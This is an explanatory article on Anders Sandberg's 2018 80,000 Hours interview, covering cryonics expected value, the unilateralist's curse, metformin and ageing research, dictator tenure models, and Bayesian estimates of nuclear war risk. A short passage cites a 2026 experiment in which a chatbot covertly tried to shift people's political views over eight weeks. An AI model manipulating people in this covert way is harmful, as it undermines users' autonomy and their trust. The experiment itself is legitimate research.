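# Anders Sandberg on Ending Ageing, Solar Storms and the Yearly Risk of Nuclear War (80,000 Hours Podcast #33, 2018)

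## The interview and its ways of reasoning about risk

In episode 33 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, released in 2018, Robert Wiblin interviews Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who studies unlikely events with very large consequences. Wiblin was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to use their careers to solve pressing global problems. Sandberg argues that slowing ageing deserves far more money, puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year, and warns that a solar storm, in which material from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, could break power grids.

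The interview is the second half of one long conversation. 80,000 Hours released the first half three weeks earlier as episode 29. In it, Sandberg discussed settling space and why nobody has seen aliens. One suggestion was that they are lying dormant until the universe cools, when the same energy will allow far more computation. The second half went online on 29 May 2018 with a full transcript, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), and 80,000 Hours reissued it in January 2020. A later conversation, 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023), followed as episode 165 on 6 October 2023.

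In 2018 Sandberg was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that worked on humanity's long-term prospects. He had worked there since 2007, after a year at the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, according to his University of Oxford career page, *Anders Sandberg*. The post ended in 2024, according to unNatural Selection's *Neurotech*, a later podcast interview, and he now works at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures, part of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. His staff page at the Institute for Futures Studies, *Anders Sandberg*, lists a 2003 doctorate from Stockholm University on neural network models of memory.

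Sandberg calls himself very much a generalist, and the conversation moves between biology, physics and ethics. But the same few ways of reasoning about probability recur throughout, and they are easier to judge on small examples first, before they are applied to the large subjects.

### Value times probability

Sandberg has a life insurance policy that will pay for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. The defence he gives Wiblin and Harris is an expected value: the worth of an outcome multiplied by the probability of getting it. For the worth he takes $7 million, a standard figure for the statistical value of a life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. For the probability he says only that it is better than 5%. At exactly 5%, the sum is

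$7,000,000 × 0.05 = $350,000

and the policy is a good buy if the premiums come to less than that over the years. Sandberg does not say what the premiums are. It is easy to run the sum backwards, however. Someone whose premiums would total $70,000 (an invented figure) needs only a 1% chance of revival to break even, so the conclusion can absorb a fair amount of pessimism about cryonics. It cannot absorb any amount. At one chance in 10,000, the freezing is worth $700.

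Both inputs are rough estimates. Nobody has revived a frozen person, so the 5% can't be based on past successes, and Sandberg doesn't say how he arrived at it. The $7 million comes from how people trade money against tiny risks. Sandberg extends it to a whole life by imagining that he would go $7 million into debt to survive, then work it off. A revived person might get a far longer life than the one that ended, or a far worse one, and a single number has to cover all these possibilities.

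Sandberg uses the calculation only to justify paying for cryonics himself, because the $350,000 measures what survival is worth to him. A health service or a charity would have to consider what else the same money could do for other people, and Sandberg thinks cryonics is probably a relatively inefficient way to save years of life. He says it would be "relatively conceited" to claim public money on the grounds that one's own life is so valuable.

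### Yearly probability, hazard rate and return period

The cryonics sum needs one probability for one event. A nuclear war or a solar storm could come in any year, so the natural quantity is a yearly probability, the chance that the event happens within a given year. Call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one event is

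1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Yearly probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.67% | 6.5% | 28.4% | 48.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

Adding up a 1% yearly risk over 50 years gives 50%, which is too high because it counts a history with two wars twice. At 0.1% a year, addition gives 5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

The table also shows how much the width of a range like Sandberg's matters. At 0.1% a year, a war is unlikely within a 50-year working lifetime, while at 1% the chance is about two in five. Someone who gives the two rates equal credence should average the two 50-year probabilities, which gives 22.2%. Averaging the annual rates first and then compounding gives 24.1%, which is slightly too high.

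A hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next short period, given that it has lasted until now. For a human adult, the hazard of death rises with age, so a single yearly figure would mislead. Other hazards may stay constant. In the third interview, Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that the risk of collapse does not seem to rise as a civilisation gets older. He infers that civilisations mostly end through bad luck rather than a build-up of decadence. A constant hazard gives a half-life, as with radioactive atoms, of about 69 years at 1% a year and about 693 years at 0.1%.

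Engineers and geologists often express a yearly probability as a return period, the average time between events of a given size. A return period of 150 years means a yearly probability of one in 150, or about 0.67%. Over any 150 years, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%, so the chance of none is more than one in three. If the risk is the same every year, 150 years without an event don't make one overdue, because the chance for the next year is still 0.67%.

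### Selection effects and the unilateralist's curse

A yearly probability usually comes from counting past events, and the count is wrong if some cases disappeared before anyone could observe them, which is called a selection effect. Sandberg's example is a club of billionaires who explain which decisions made them rich. Many were simply lucky, but the people who made similar decisions and lost everything are not in the club. Hedge funds similarly look better than they are because the prospectus leaves out the failures. Sandberg has applied the idea to catastrophes that would have left nobody alive to count them (the "anthropic shadow"), which complicates his estimate for nuclear war.

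Judgements can pass through a filter too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take some step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want the common good and each judges the matter alone. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each member has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good idea. Nothing happens only if all *N* members judge correctly, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is

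1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 5%, that chance is 22.6% for five members, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. The formula is the same as for compounding yearly risk, with people in place of years. In one of the paper's imagined cases, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. In a real case, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

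The group in this model acts too often because the most favourable estimate decides, even though nobody is selfish or leans towards action. The 64.2% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the nations' errors are independent. If all twenty nations relied on the same faulty climate model, they would err together, and the chance that somebody sprays would fall towards the 5% of a single nation. The figure is therefore too high for people who share teachers, data and newspapers.

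Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* by treating each person's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. If the action is only mildly harmful, somebody nearly always misjudges it. Very harmful actions are less likely to be taken in this model because only a very large error would make them look beneficial, but this protection disappears if people's errors grow along with the stakes.

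Wiblin likens this to the winner's curse in auctions, and Sandberg replies that the paper's name is a riff on it. When several bidders estimate what a company is worth, the one who guessed highest wins, and so tends to overpay even if the estimates are right on average. Experienced bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate, because they ask what the company is worth given that everyone else thought it was worth less. A would-be unilateralist can make the same correction by asking what the step is worth given that nobody else who could take it wants to. In one version of the model, where the true value and the errors are equally spread out, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two people the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people to one standard deviation.

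Few people will do that calculation, so the paper proposes a rule of thumb called the principle of conformity. Under this rule, people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way to comply is to pool information and reasoning before anyone decides. Another is to accept a vote or an existing institution's decision while continuing to disagree with it, or "comply in action, defy in thought". With five people and a 5% error rate, requiring three of them to agree reduces the chance of going ahead with the harmful step from 22.6% to about 0.1%, again assuming independent errors.

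Consulting others is difficult when the information itself is dangerous, because asking around would leak it. In the interview, Sandberg proposes building institutions with a trusted third party who could compare people's judgements without spreading the information. Without such institutions, he recommends caution. Wiblin adds that if you have an idea that many people must have had, and nobody has written it up, perhaps they all saw a reason not to.

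The same principle applies when any one party can veto a plan, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic party then decides the outcome and good plans fail too often, so a lone objector has the same reason to hesitate as a lone enthusiast.

Conformity can also suppress useful dissent, and the same arithmetic measures how much. Suppose a step is good but unpopular, so that each of five people has only a 40% chance of seeing its merit. It happens 92% of the time if any one of them may act alone, but only 32% of the time if three must agree. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet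 if he had followed an imaginary vote among them.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several replies. People may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest, which would be another selection effect. The vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed the leak. And even if lone action has done more good than harm so far, that may be because custom and authority held people back too much, and the curse happened to counteract this.

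*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to that last concession. It argues that people are still held back by their tendency to copy those around them, by loyalty to their friends, and by the risks of dissent, which range from a missed promotion to prison. It also argues that a general rule of conformity would hold people back further, and that anyone who wants to stop a particular act should point to a particular harm. This seems right about most of science and politics. The essay is less convincing about dangerous fields such as weapons technology, where it claims that the harms are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. In the late 1970s, for example, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy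 was fuelling the Cold War.

One commenter under the essay points out that the Ellsberg case fits the model poorly, since many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore poor evidence about the common good. Another commenter suggests that people should form their views independently and pool them before acting, which is close to the paper's own slogan and preserves much of what the objection is meant to protect. This would not have helped Ellsberg, because the action he was considering was itself to speak out.

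Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepts the theory in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016) but observes that institutions already manage many such situations. A chemist with a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Armstrong would reserve extra caution for extreme but improbable harms, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where there may be no later stage. Research that makes flu viruses more dangerous is one example. There is little data, so estimates depend heavily on the modeller and differ widely, which makes the curse worse. This is probably the best answer to the worry about dissent, because it gives a way to distinguish cases like Ellsberg's from the release of an engineered virus.

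*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, offers a more technical correction. It argues that informal discussions treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, when it affects those who act on their first estimate. Agents who make the bidder's correction largely avoid it, as the 2016 paper also says, though they need some idea of how many others are in their position.

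### Sleep, robots and forecasts

Wiblin estimates that needing one hour less sleep a night would add about three years of waking life, but Sandberg expects trouble from any attempt to abolish sleep. Evolution has kept sleep even though it exposes animals to predators, and laboratory animals die without it, so improving sleep looks safer than eliminating it. Sandberg also objects to a campaign against sex robots that modelled itself on the one against killer robots. A ban on killer robots would directly prevent some killing, but sex robots would do harm indirectly, by encouraging people to treat each other as objects, which has many other causes. Wiblin answers that a ban could still make sense if the effect were large and the ban came early. Sandberg says persuasive machines may matter more than either kind of robot and are harder to restrict because persuasion is subtle. In a field experiment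 with 3,160 participants, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved attitudes on an economic policy by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Sandberg also tries to write down predictions with probabilities each year and score them afterwards. His latest scores showed decent calibration in the middle of the range and some overconfidence about events he had thought nearly certain. Forecasts about rare disasters fall at that end of the range, because a 1% yearly risk means a 99% chance that the disaster won't happen that year.

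## Slowing ageing, and whether dictators would rule for longer

Sandberg tells Wiblin and Harris that about 100,000 people die every day of conditions related to ageing, or roughly 36 million a year. Medicine treats heart disease, cancer, diabetes and Alzheimer's as separate problems. Sandberg argues that ageing is the root cause of many such diseases, which account for almost half of all lost years of life, and that slowing it would delay them together. Curing any one of them achieves less than it seems to, because an 80-year-old man who survives cancer still has an 80-year-old heart and brain.

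Sandberg says the American ageing institute works a great deal on these diseases and relatively little on their underlying causes. Many biologists avoid talking about life extension, meaning medicine that slows or reverses ageing itself, because it sounds like snake oil. Sandberg thinks the science no longer deserves that reputation. A few genetic changes let nematode worms live several times longer than normal, and researchers then found many ways to lengthen the lives of mice.

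Another argument for slowing ageing is economic, and is known as the longevity dividend. Older people who stay healthy work more, pay more tax and spend less time in hospital, so society gets back part of what the research costs. But public finances would get worse if the medicine prolonged the last, frail decade of life, and people wouldn't pay much of the extra tax if they stayed fit but all still retired at 65.

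One reason to keep people alive, rather than have new people replace them, is that a death destroys decades of skill and experience. Sandberg thinks different kinds of experience multiply each other's usefulness, but that this takes more time than a normal career allows. He grants that the value of simply being alive is about the same for new people.

Even so, Sandberg thinks existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, probably matters more than ageing. He therefore wants the money for ageing research to come from health budgets, where he thinks too much is spent on symptoms. Wiblin suggests moving a few per cent of those budgets, or even 10%, and supposes that patients would be better off within ten years. Sandberg agrees. Ten years looks optimistic, given how long one cheap and familiar drug has gone without a trial.

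### Metformin

Doctors have prescribed metformin for type 2 diabetes for more than 60 years. In 2018 Sandberg described the odd observation that diabetics who took it seemed to outlive healthy people of the same age. He was seriously considering taking it, and Wiblin planned to start in middle age.

The observation came from British patient data, and a later Danish study found lower mortality only at first. Nir Barzilai, metformin's best-known scientific advocate, calls both studies flawed in the Lifespan.io interview *Nir Barzilai*. Neither assigned the drug at random, and a selection effect could easily produce the British result. Patients whose diabetes worsens tend to move on to other drugs, so a study that counts people only while they take metformin would lose these patients shortly before they became seriously ill and keep the ones who were doing well. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging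 Part 5*, from a series sympathetic to testing the drug, also calls the British study flawed.

Barzilai says the Danish result is also biased, because the people a drug saves still die later, and the difference between the two groups then shrinks. That can happen, but the data would look much the same if metformin had no lasting effect.

Randomised evidence is better, but so far it has mostly been disappointing. The Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial, tested metformin and lifestyle changes in people at risk of diabetes, and stopped a year early because both clearly worked. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports that two decades later, researchers checked 1,173 participants for accumulated chronic illness. The lifestyle group had done better than the placebo group, but the metformin group had not. Barzilai objects to such follow-ups because,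 after the trial ended, some people in the control group started metformin and some in the metformin group stopped. That mixing would make any benefit of the drug harder to detect, but it would also do so for the lifestyle programme, whose benefit was still visible.

The physician Peter Attia discusses another trial, in which 1,874 non-diabetic men with metastatic prostate cancer received hormone therapy with or without metformin. The drug did not improve overall survival. Attia notes that the men may have received it too late, since the earlier studies had linked metformin to fewer new cancers rather than to better survival with existing ones.

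Barzilai's favourite evidence is a trial in which metformin halved deaths from COVID and cases of long COVID. The trial missed its primary endpoint, which concerned low blood oxygen. Barzilai thinks that endpoint was silly, and it may have been, but researchers who look at several outcomes will sometimes find a good result by chance. Although Barzilai is the drug's leading champion, he says that anyone under 50 without diabetes who takes it is making a mistake, especially if they are trying to build muscle. Wiblin thought the 40s were the best time to start. In a reanalysis of mouse data, metformin had no benefit in the first half of life and performed much better in the second.

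A trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) is supposed to settle the matter. According to *The TAME Trial*, the American Federation for Aging Research's official page, it would follow over 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions for six years. The main outcome would combine heart disease, cancer, cognitive decline and death, so the trial would not give a separate result for lifespan. If it succeeds, the US drug regulator might accept ageing as something a medicine can treat.

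Sandberg spoke in 2018 as if the TAME trial of metformin was about to start, but it still hasn't. Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded* puts the cost at $45–70 million, of which the American ageing institute had set aside about $5 million. Companies have little reason to pay for the rest because metformin is a cheap generic. Barzilai says that ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is now handling the project, and that the organisers are waiting because they hope to test four classes of drug side by side. He also expects the drug company Eli Lilly to run a similar trial of one of its GLP-1 drugs, the class used for diabetes and weight loss. Montanari, in *Metformina, il farmaco per il diabete*, reported in September 2026 that the large trial had still not taken place. A scientific review described in Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising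 Candidate* (2026) concludes that researchers have yet to identify who would benefit, and by what measure.

The TAME delay supports Sandberg's complaint about neglect, but it isn't evidence that metformin works. His remark about diabetics outliving healthy people now looks like a weak reason to take the drug.

### Rapamycin, senolytics and the right to experiment

Sandberg would accept riskier drugs for older people. He says experimental drugs are "probably a stupid idea" for the young. In middle age metformin may be reasonable, and someone in their 60s might try rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system after transplants, or the more radical senolytics, which kill aged cells. Barzilai concedes that rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice more than metformin does. But laboratory mice have few infections to fight, so a drug that weakens immunity may do more harm in humans. Senolytics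 also have to spare healthy cells, which is difficult. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, finds that funding for anti-ageing medicine is growing but that the field has yet to recover from public failures in earlier waves of enthusiasm.

It can make sense to take more risk with age. Suppose a drug kills one user in 200. For a young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, it would multiply that risk by six. About 30% of centenarians die within a year, according to Barzilai, so the drug would raise their risk only to about 30.5%. But the possible gain also shrinks with age, because a centenarian has fewer years to gain, and a drug that slows ageing may work too gradually to help them at all.

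Sandberg's condition is that people who experiment should let researchers monitor them and share the data. At present they do it privately, so nobody learns from it. This is sensible, but data from volunteers would have the same problem as the British metformin study, because people who seek out rapamycin are probably richer and more careful about their health than most people. Registries could catch serious side effects, but to measure a modest benefit, researchers would need a comparison group, ideally assigned at random.

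### The dictator model

Wiblin raises a different kind of objection. Authoritarian governments have often ended when the leader died, so if Kim Jong-un never aged, North Korea might never change. Sandberg had already tried to measure this, using databases of political leaders and a Cox proportional hazards model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(*βx*)

Here *h*(*t*) is a ruler's hazard rate for losing power after time *t* in office. The baseline *h*₀(*t*) depends only on time in office. The ruler's age is *x*, and *β* measures how strongly age affects the hazard. If *β* were 0.03 per year, a ruler of 80 would face about 2.5 times the hazard of a ruler of 50 who had been in office equally long. To model a ruler who doesn't age, one can hold *x* fixed while *t* increases.

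Sandberg found that dictators who didn't age would rule for an average of four years longer than the current average of about 12. New dictators have many enemies and often fall quickly. Their risk of losing power drops as they get rid of competitors, then climbs slowly, partly because of age. Sandberg says few die at home in bed, and most fall to the "other scary people" around them.

If, for simplicity, a ruler's chance of leaving power is the same every year, average tenure is one divided by that chance. An average of 12 years then implies an 8.3% chance each year, and four more years of tenure lowers it to 6.25%. Removing ageing therefore cuts the yearly chance by a quarter, which means ageing caused about a quarter of exits.

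This is more than deaths in office can explain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, sort leaders by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Among those who need the fewest, 13% died in office. Much of the remainder could come from rulers whom others pushed out because they were old or ill, and the paper explains why this happens. A dictator's supporters stay loyal because they expect future favours. Let *s* be the chance that the ruler survives into the next period, and *g* the chance that a new ruler would keep a given supporter. A loyal supporter of an established ruler then keeps their place with probability

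*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

If *g* is 10%, loyalty to a healthy ruler is nearly a guarantee. This falls to 55% when *s* is 50%, and to 10% if the ruler is certain to die, which is no better than joining a rival. In data on 1,473 leaders, the risk of overthrow was nearly four times as high in the year when a chronic illness would kill the leader. Ten more years of age raised the risk of removal under the normal rules by about 10%, of coups and revolts by 60%, and of death in office by 120%.

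Sandberg's model can capture part of this effect because it measures how age changes the risk of losing power for any reason. But the rivals in the data all knew that the ruler would die eventually. If they knew the ruler would not, supporters would have more reason to stay loyal, but an ambitious deputy would have less reason to wait, and nobody has observed which effect would be stronger.

Sandberg has apparently never published the model, so outsiders can't check which rulers it covers. That matters because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report a mean tenure of only about five years for leaders who need the fewest supporters. They also consider a Cox model unsuitable for comparing democracies with autocracies, because it assumes that hazards stay in the same proportion over time. The hazard falls steeply for autocrats who survive their first years but stays nearly flat for democratic leaders.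 Their own Cox analysis still gave similar results on health, so this may not change Sandberg's answer much. A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, a 2024 LessWrong discussion, presents the four-year figure as "some data", with a link to another forum thread.

### Stalin and the rare ruler who lasts

Bryan Caplan, an economist whom 80,000 Hours had interviewed in the previous episode, is far more worried. According to the 80,000 Hours programme notes, he thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had become immortal. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview. An 80% chance of lasting that long requires a hazard of about 0.34% a year, 18 times lower than the 6.25% above. At 6.25%, the chance would be under 2%. Stalin was much more secure than the average dictator, so his actual chance was probably somewhere between the two, but 80% allows for very little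 risk of coups, lost wars or accidents over 65 years.

The more serious criticism is that the danger lies with the few rulers who might stay in power for a very long time, rather than with the average. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes this point in a comment under his Effective Altruism Forum post *Against immortality?* (2022), where he finds Sandberg's data only somewhat reassuring. If 2% of dictators could stay in power for 1,000 years, that alone would raise average tenure by about 20 years, five times Sandberg's estimate.

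An estimate of four years doesn't rule this out, because every ruler in the data aged. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studies 181 authoritarian leaders in power between 1992 and 2019. Two per cent of them would be about four people, and all four would appear in the data as old men who died in office. A constant 6.25% hazard gives a ruler less than one chance in a billion billion billion of reaching 1,000 years, but that number comes entirely from extending the curve far beyond any observed reign.

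The same study gives some support to the worry. Among leaders who had ruled for 20 years or more, death was the most common way to leave office, at 31% of exits. The share was 40% for those who had concentrated power in their own hands, and 50% if they were also at least 65. Sandberg is right that few dictators die in bed, but this is much less true of long-ruling dictators who hold power personally, the ones people would most want to see gone.

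Other commenters reply to Cotton-Barratt that life extension would also preserve great scientists and reformers, who outnumber tyrants and cooperate better. Cotton-Barratt answers that a tyrant would target those people. Another commenter points out that accidents and violence would still kill people who don't age, and estimates a median lifespan of about 700 years. At that rate, only 37% of people would reach 1,000, even without enemies. This makes a thousand-year reign less likely, but a 200-year reign would still be bad.

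*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, like other arguments for treating ageing, asks why ageing should be the only disease people hesitate to cure. Cotton-Barratt would gladly lengthen lives by 10% or 50%, and hesitates only at a hundredfold increase. Since research is likely to add years gradually, there should be time to see how politics responds. That response is worth watching because of the risk of permanent tyranny, but the risk is a poor reason not to test a drug like metformin.

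### What changes when a dictator dies

A dictator's death usually doesn't lead to something better, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016), though Wiblin's worry also assumes that it does. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. When a death brought down the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives about a 4% chance of democracy within a year of a ruler's death, compared with about 26% after other exits.

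Part of the gap is a selection effect, because rulers who die in office are the ones nobody managed to overthrow. The magazine Prospect argues the opposite, that a dictator's death releases long-suppressed resentment and empowers enemies. That fits some highly personal regimes. When the leader died, 22% of such regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of those with strong parties or militaries, but most survived. A successor can also govern differently within the same system. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite Jones and Olken's finding that economic growth differs significantly between successive leaders when a natural death or accident forces the change.

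Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* (2025) that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical advances and improved methods of keeping power explain the rise better than later entry into office does. Nyrup links older dictators to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

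It is unclear how much of this would apply to rulers who stayed biologically young. *No Country for Old Men*, an economics paper covering dictators in 116 countries, finds that economic growth falls as a ruler's time horizon shortens. If that is right, life extension might help growth. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that economies grew faster as chronically ill leaders approached death, perhaps because those leaders had to buy loyalty.

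Rulers have noticed the possibility. Stalin had a life-extension programme. In September 2025 an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and whether people could live to 150. Putin later confirmed the subject to reporters, but the exchange is evidence of interest, not of any treatment.

### Stagnation and term limits

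Sandberg expects more trouble in universities than in dictatorships. A professor who never declined would keep getting better at academic intrigue and might hold a post forever. This concern is behind the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, usually credited to the physicist Max Planck. Sandberg calls the evidence mixed because existing researchers accepted some scientific revolutions, while others seem to have needed a new generation.

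The same worry applies to politics. A commenter under Cotton-Barratt's post cites Paul Abramson and Ronald Inglehart for the view that values change largely as generations replace one another. Another replies that old people lose their curiosity for biological reasons and that treatment could reverse this. But people become slow to change their moral views long before their minds decline, so younger brains might not help much. Wiblin, however, mentions a British study in which political views became more flexible again after retirement, and Sandberg suspects that leaving a job frees people from the interests that came with it. If so, life extension could make politics more rigid by keeping people at work for longer, and those extra working years are also the source of much of the longevity dividend.

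Sandberg's remedy is term limits, perhaps a rule that nobody may hold the same job for more than a century. A university or court could enforce such a rule because someone other than the jobholder controls the appointment. Cotton-Barratt likes the idea but doubts that societies would adopt it.

It is weaker still for dictators. A commenter under *Forever Leaders* objects that ignoring merely legal limits is what makes someone a dictator. *After Putin* cites research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed, so term limits stop some leaders. But of 13 authoritarian rulers who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office. Putin reset the count of his terms in 2020 and can legally remain president until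 2036, when he would be 83.

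## The yearly chance of nuclear war

Wiblin often hears that nuclear war can't be very likely, because nuclear weapons have existed for about 70 years without one. Sandberg agrees that the long peace is evidence, but says it still leaves a yearly probability between 0.1% and 1%. He points out that nobody would board a plane with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing.

### Seventy years of peace

Sandberg's calculation starts from ignorance. Before looking at any evidence, he treats every yearly probability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior). Each peaceful year then counts against the higher values, because *n* of them in a row have a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by this chance and rescales the result so that it adds up to one. That gives the posterior, the probabilities to hold once the evidence is in, with density

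(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The posterior mean is 1/(*n* + 2) and the median is 1 − 2^(−1/(*n* + 1)). For 70 years, the mean is 1.4% and the median is 0.97%. Sandberg says the answer depends a bit on which of the two one wants, but the mean is above his range of 0.1% to 1% and the median is almost at the top of it. Only 44% of the posterior falls within that range, while 49% lies above it. The method he describes would therefore give a higher range than the one he quotes.

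Seventy years without a nuclear war is fairly strong evidence against a high yearly risk, but it doesn't help much in choosing between low ones. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of going that long without a war would be under 3%. The chance would be 49% at a yearly risk of 1% and 93% at 0.1%, so the evidence favours the bottom of Sandberg's range (0.1%) over the top (1%) by less than two to one. The choice between them depends mostly on the prior probability given to each.

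The uniform prior is also somewhat strange. Before any evidence, it implies an average risk of 50% a year and less than one chance in 100 that the risk is between 0.1% and 1%. Someone might instead consider each tenfold range between 0.01% and 10% equally plausible. After 70 years without nuclear war, their mean estimate would be 0.32% and their median 0.095%. The medians from the two priors happen to fall almost exactly at the ends of Sandberg's range. He doesn't say he derived his range this way, but 0.1% to 1% is a fair summary for someone unsure which prior to use.

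The estimate also depends on how confident the prior is. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, supposes a 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the Cuban Missile Crisis and a 25% chance that such a crisis escalates, which together give a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. Sixty-two years without nuclear war then lower the average estimate to about 0.64% if the prior was broad, but only to 0.99% if it was tightly concentrated around 1%. Dynomight thinks the politics is far too complicated to justify the narrow prior, which seems right.

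The estimate also depends on what counts as a nuclear war and when the counting starts. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long studied nuclear risk, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. Starting the count in that year hardly changes the result. Counting any use of a nuclear weapon in war changes it much more, because 1945, when Hiroshima and Nagasaki were bombed, then becomes a year with an event.

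| Assumptions | Years | Mean | Median | Share between 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, as in the interview | 70 | 1.4% | 0.97% | 44% |
| Even over tenfold steps, 0.01% to 10% | 70 | 0.32% | 0.095% | 41% |
| Uniform prior, 1945 to 2026 | 81 | 1.2% | 0.84% | 48% |
| Uniform prior, 1955 to 2026 | 71 | 1.4% | 0.96% | 45% |
| Uniform prior, any use in war, 1945 included | 82 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 20% |

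All these figures are based on a constant yearly risk. Hellman also assumes one, though he notes that the real risk has varied significantly. An average that includes both October 1962 and the quiet 1990s may be a poor guide to any particular year.

### The anthropic shadow

So far, the peaceful years have been treated as ordinary data, like tosses of a coin. Sandberg worries that after a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to count them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) try to work out how far this could mislead the survivors.

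Take a stretch of the past in which a catastrophe had probability *P* of happening, and suppose that humanity would have survived it with probability *Q*. There are two ways for people to exist today. Either no catastrophe happened, with probability 1 − *P*, or one happened and humanity came through, with probability *PQ*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe is therefore

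*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Dividing *P* by this share gives the paper's measure of overconfidence:

η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

In the paper's example, a giant volcanic eruption has a one in two chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. Of the histories in which humanity survives, only one in 11 contains an eruption. This makes η 5.5, which the paper takes to mean that survivors would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. As *Q* falls towards zero, η grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly cause extinction.

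The paper deals mainly with natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It plots known impact craters by age and size, for instance, and finds no recent giant ones, as any living observer would have to. It lists nuclear war among the existential risks, but the formula has much less effect there, because most nuclear wars would leave a great many people alive. If somebody survives nine wars in ten, η can't exceed 1.11. To double the estimate for a rare event, the event would have to leave nobody about half the time. (A solar storm leaves nearly everyone alive, so the problem hardly arises there.)

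### Survival is also evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct even when the catastrophe is nearly always fatal. Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and moves in small steps to an extinction risk, checking at each step whether anything relevant has changed.

A man who tosses a coin of unknown bias many times and gets heads on 40% of the tosses should become confident that the chance of heads is close to 40%. If he has a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, but it never barked during these tosses, its silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias. Once he knows how many heads there were, the bias doesn't affect how likely the dog was to bark.

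In the next version, volcanic eruptions on Earth replace heads, and fatal eruptions replace barks. A Martian who studies the Earth's history is in the same position as the man with the dog. The Martian would survive a fatal eruption, so no shadow can affect the estimate. In the last version, someone on Earth studies the same history. The two know the same facts about eruptions and differ only in who they are. Thomas can't see how that difference could tell them anything about volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate.

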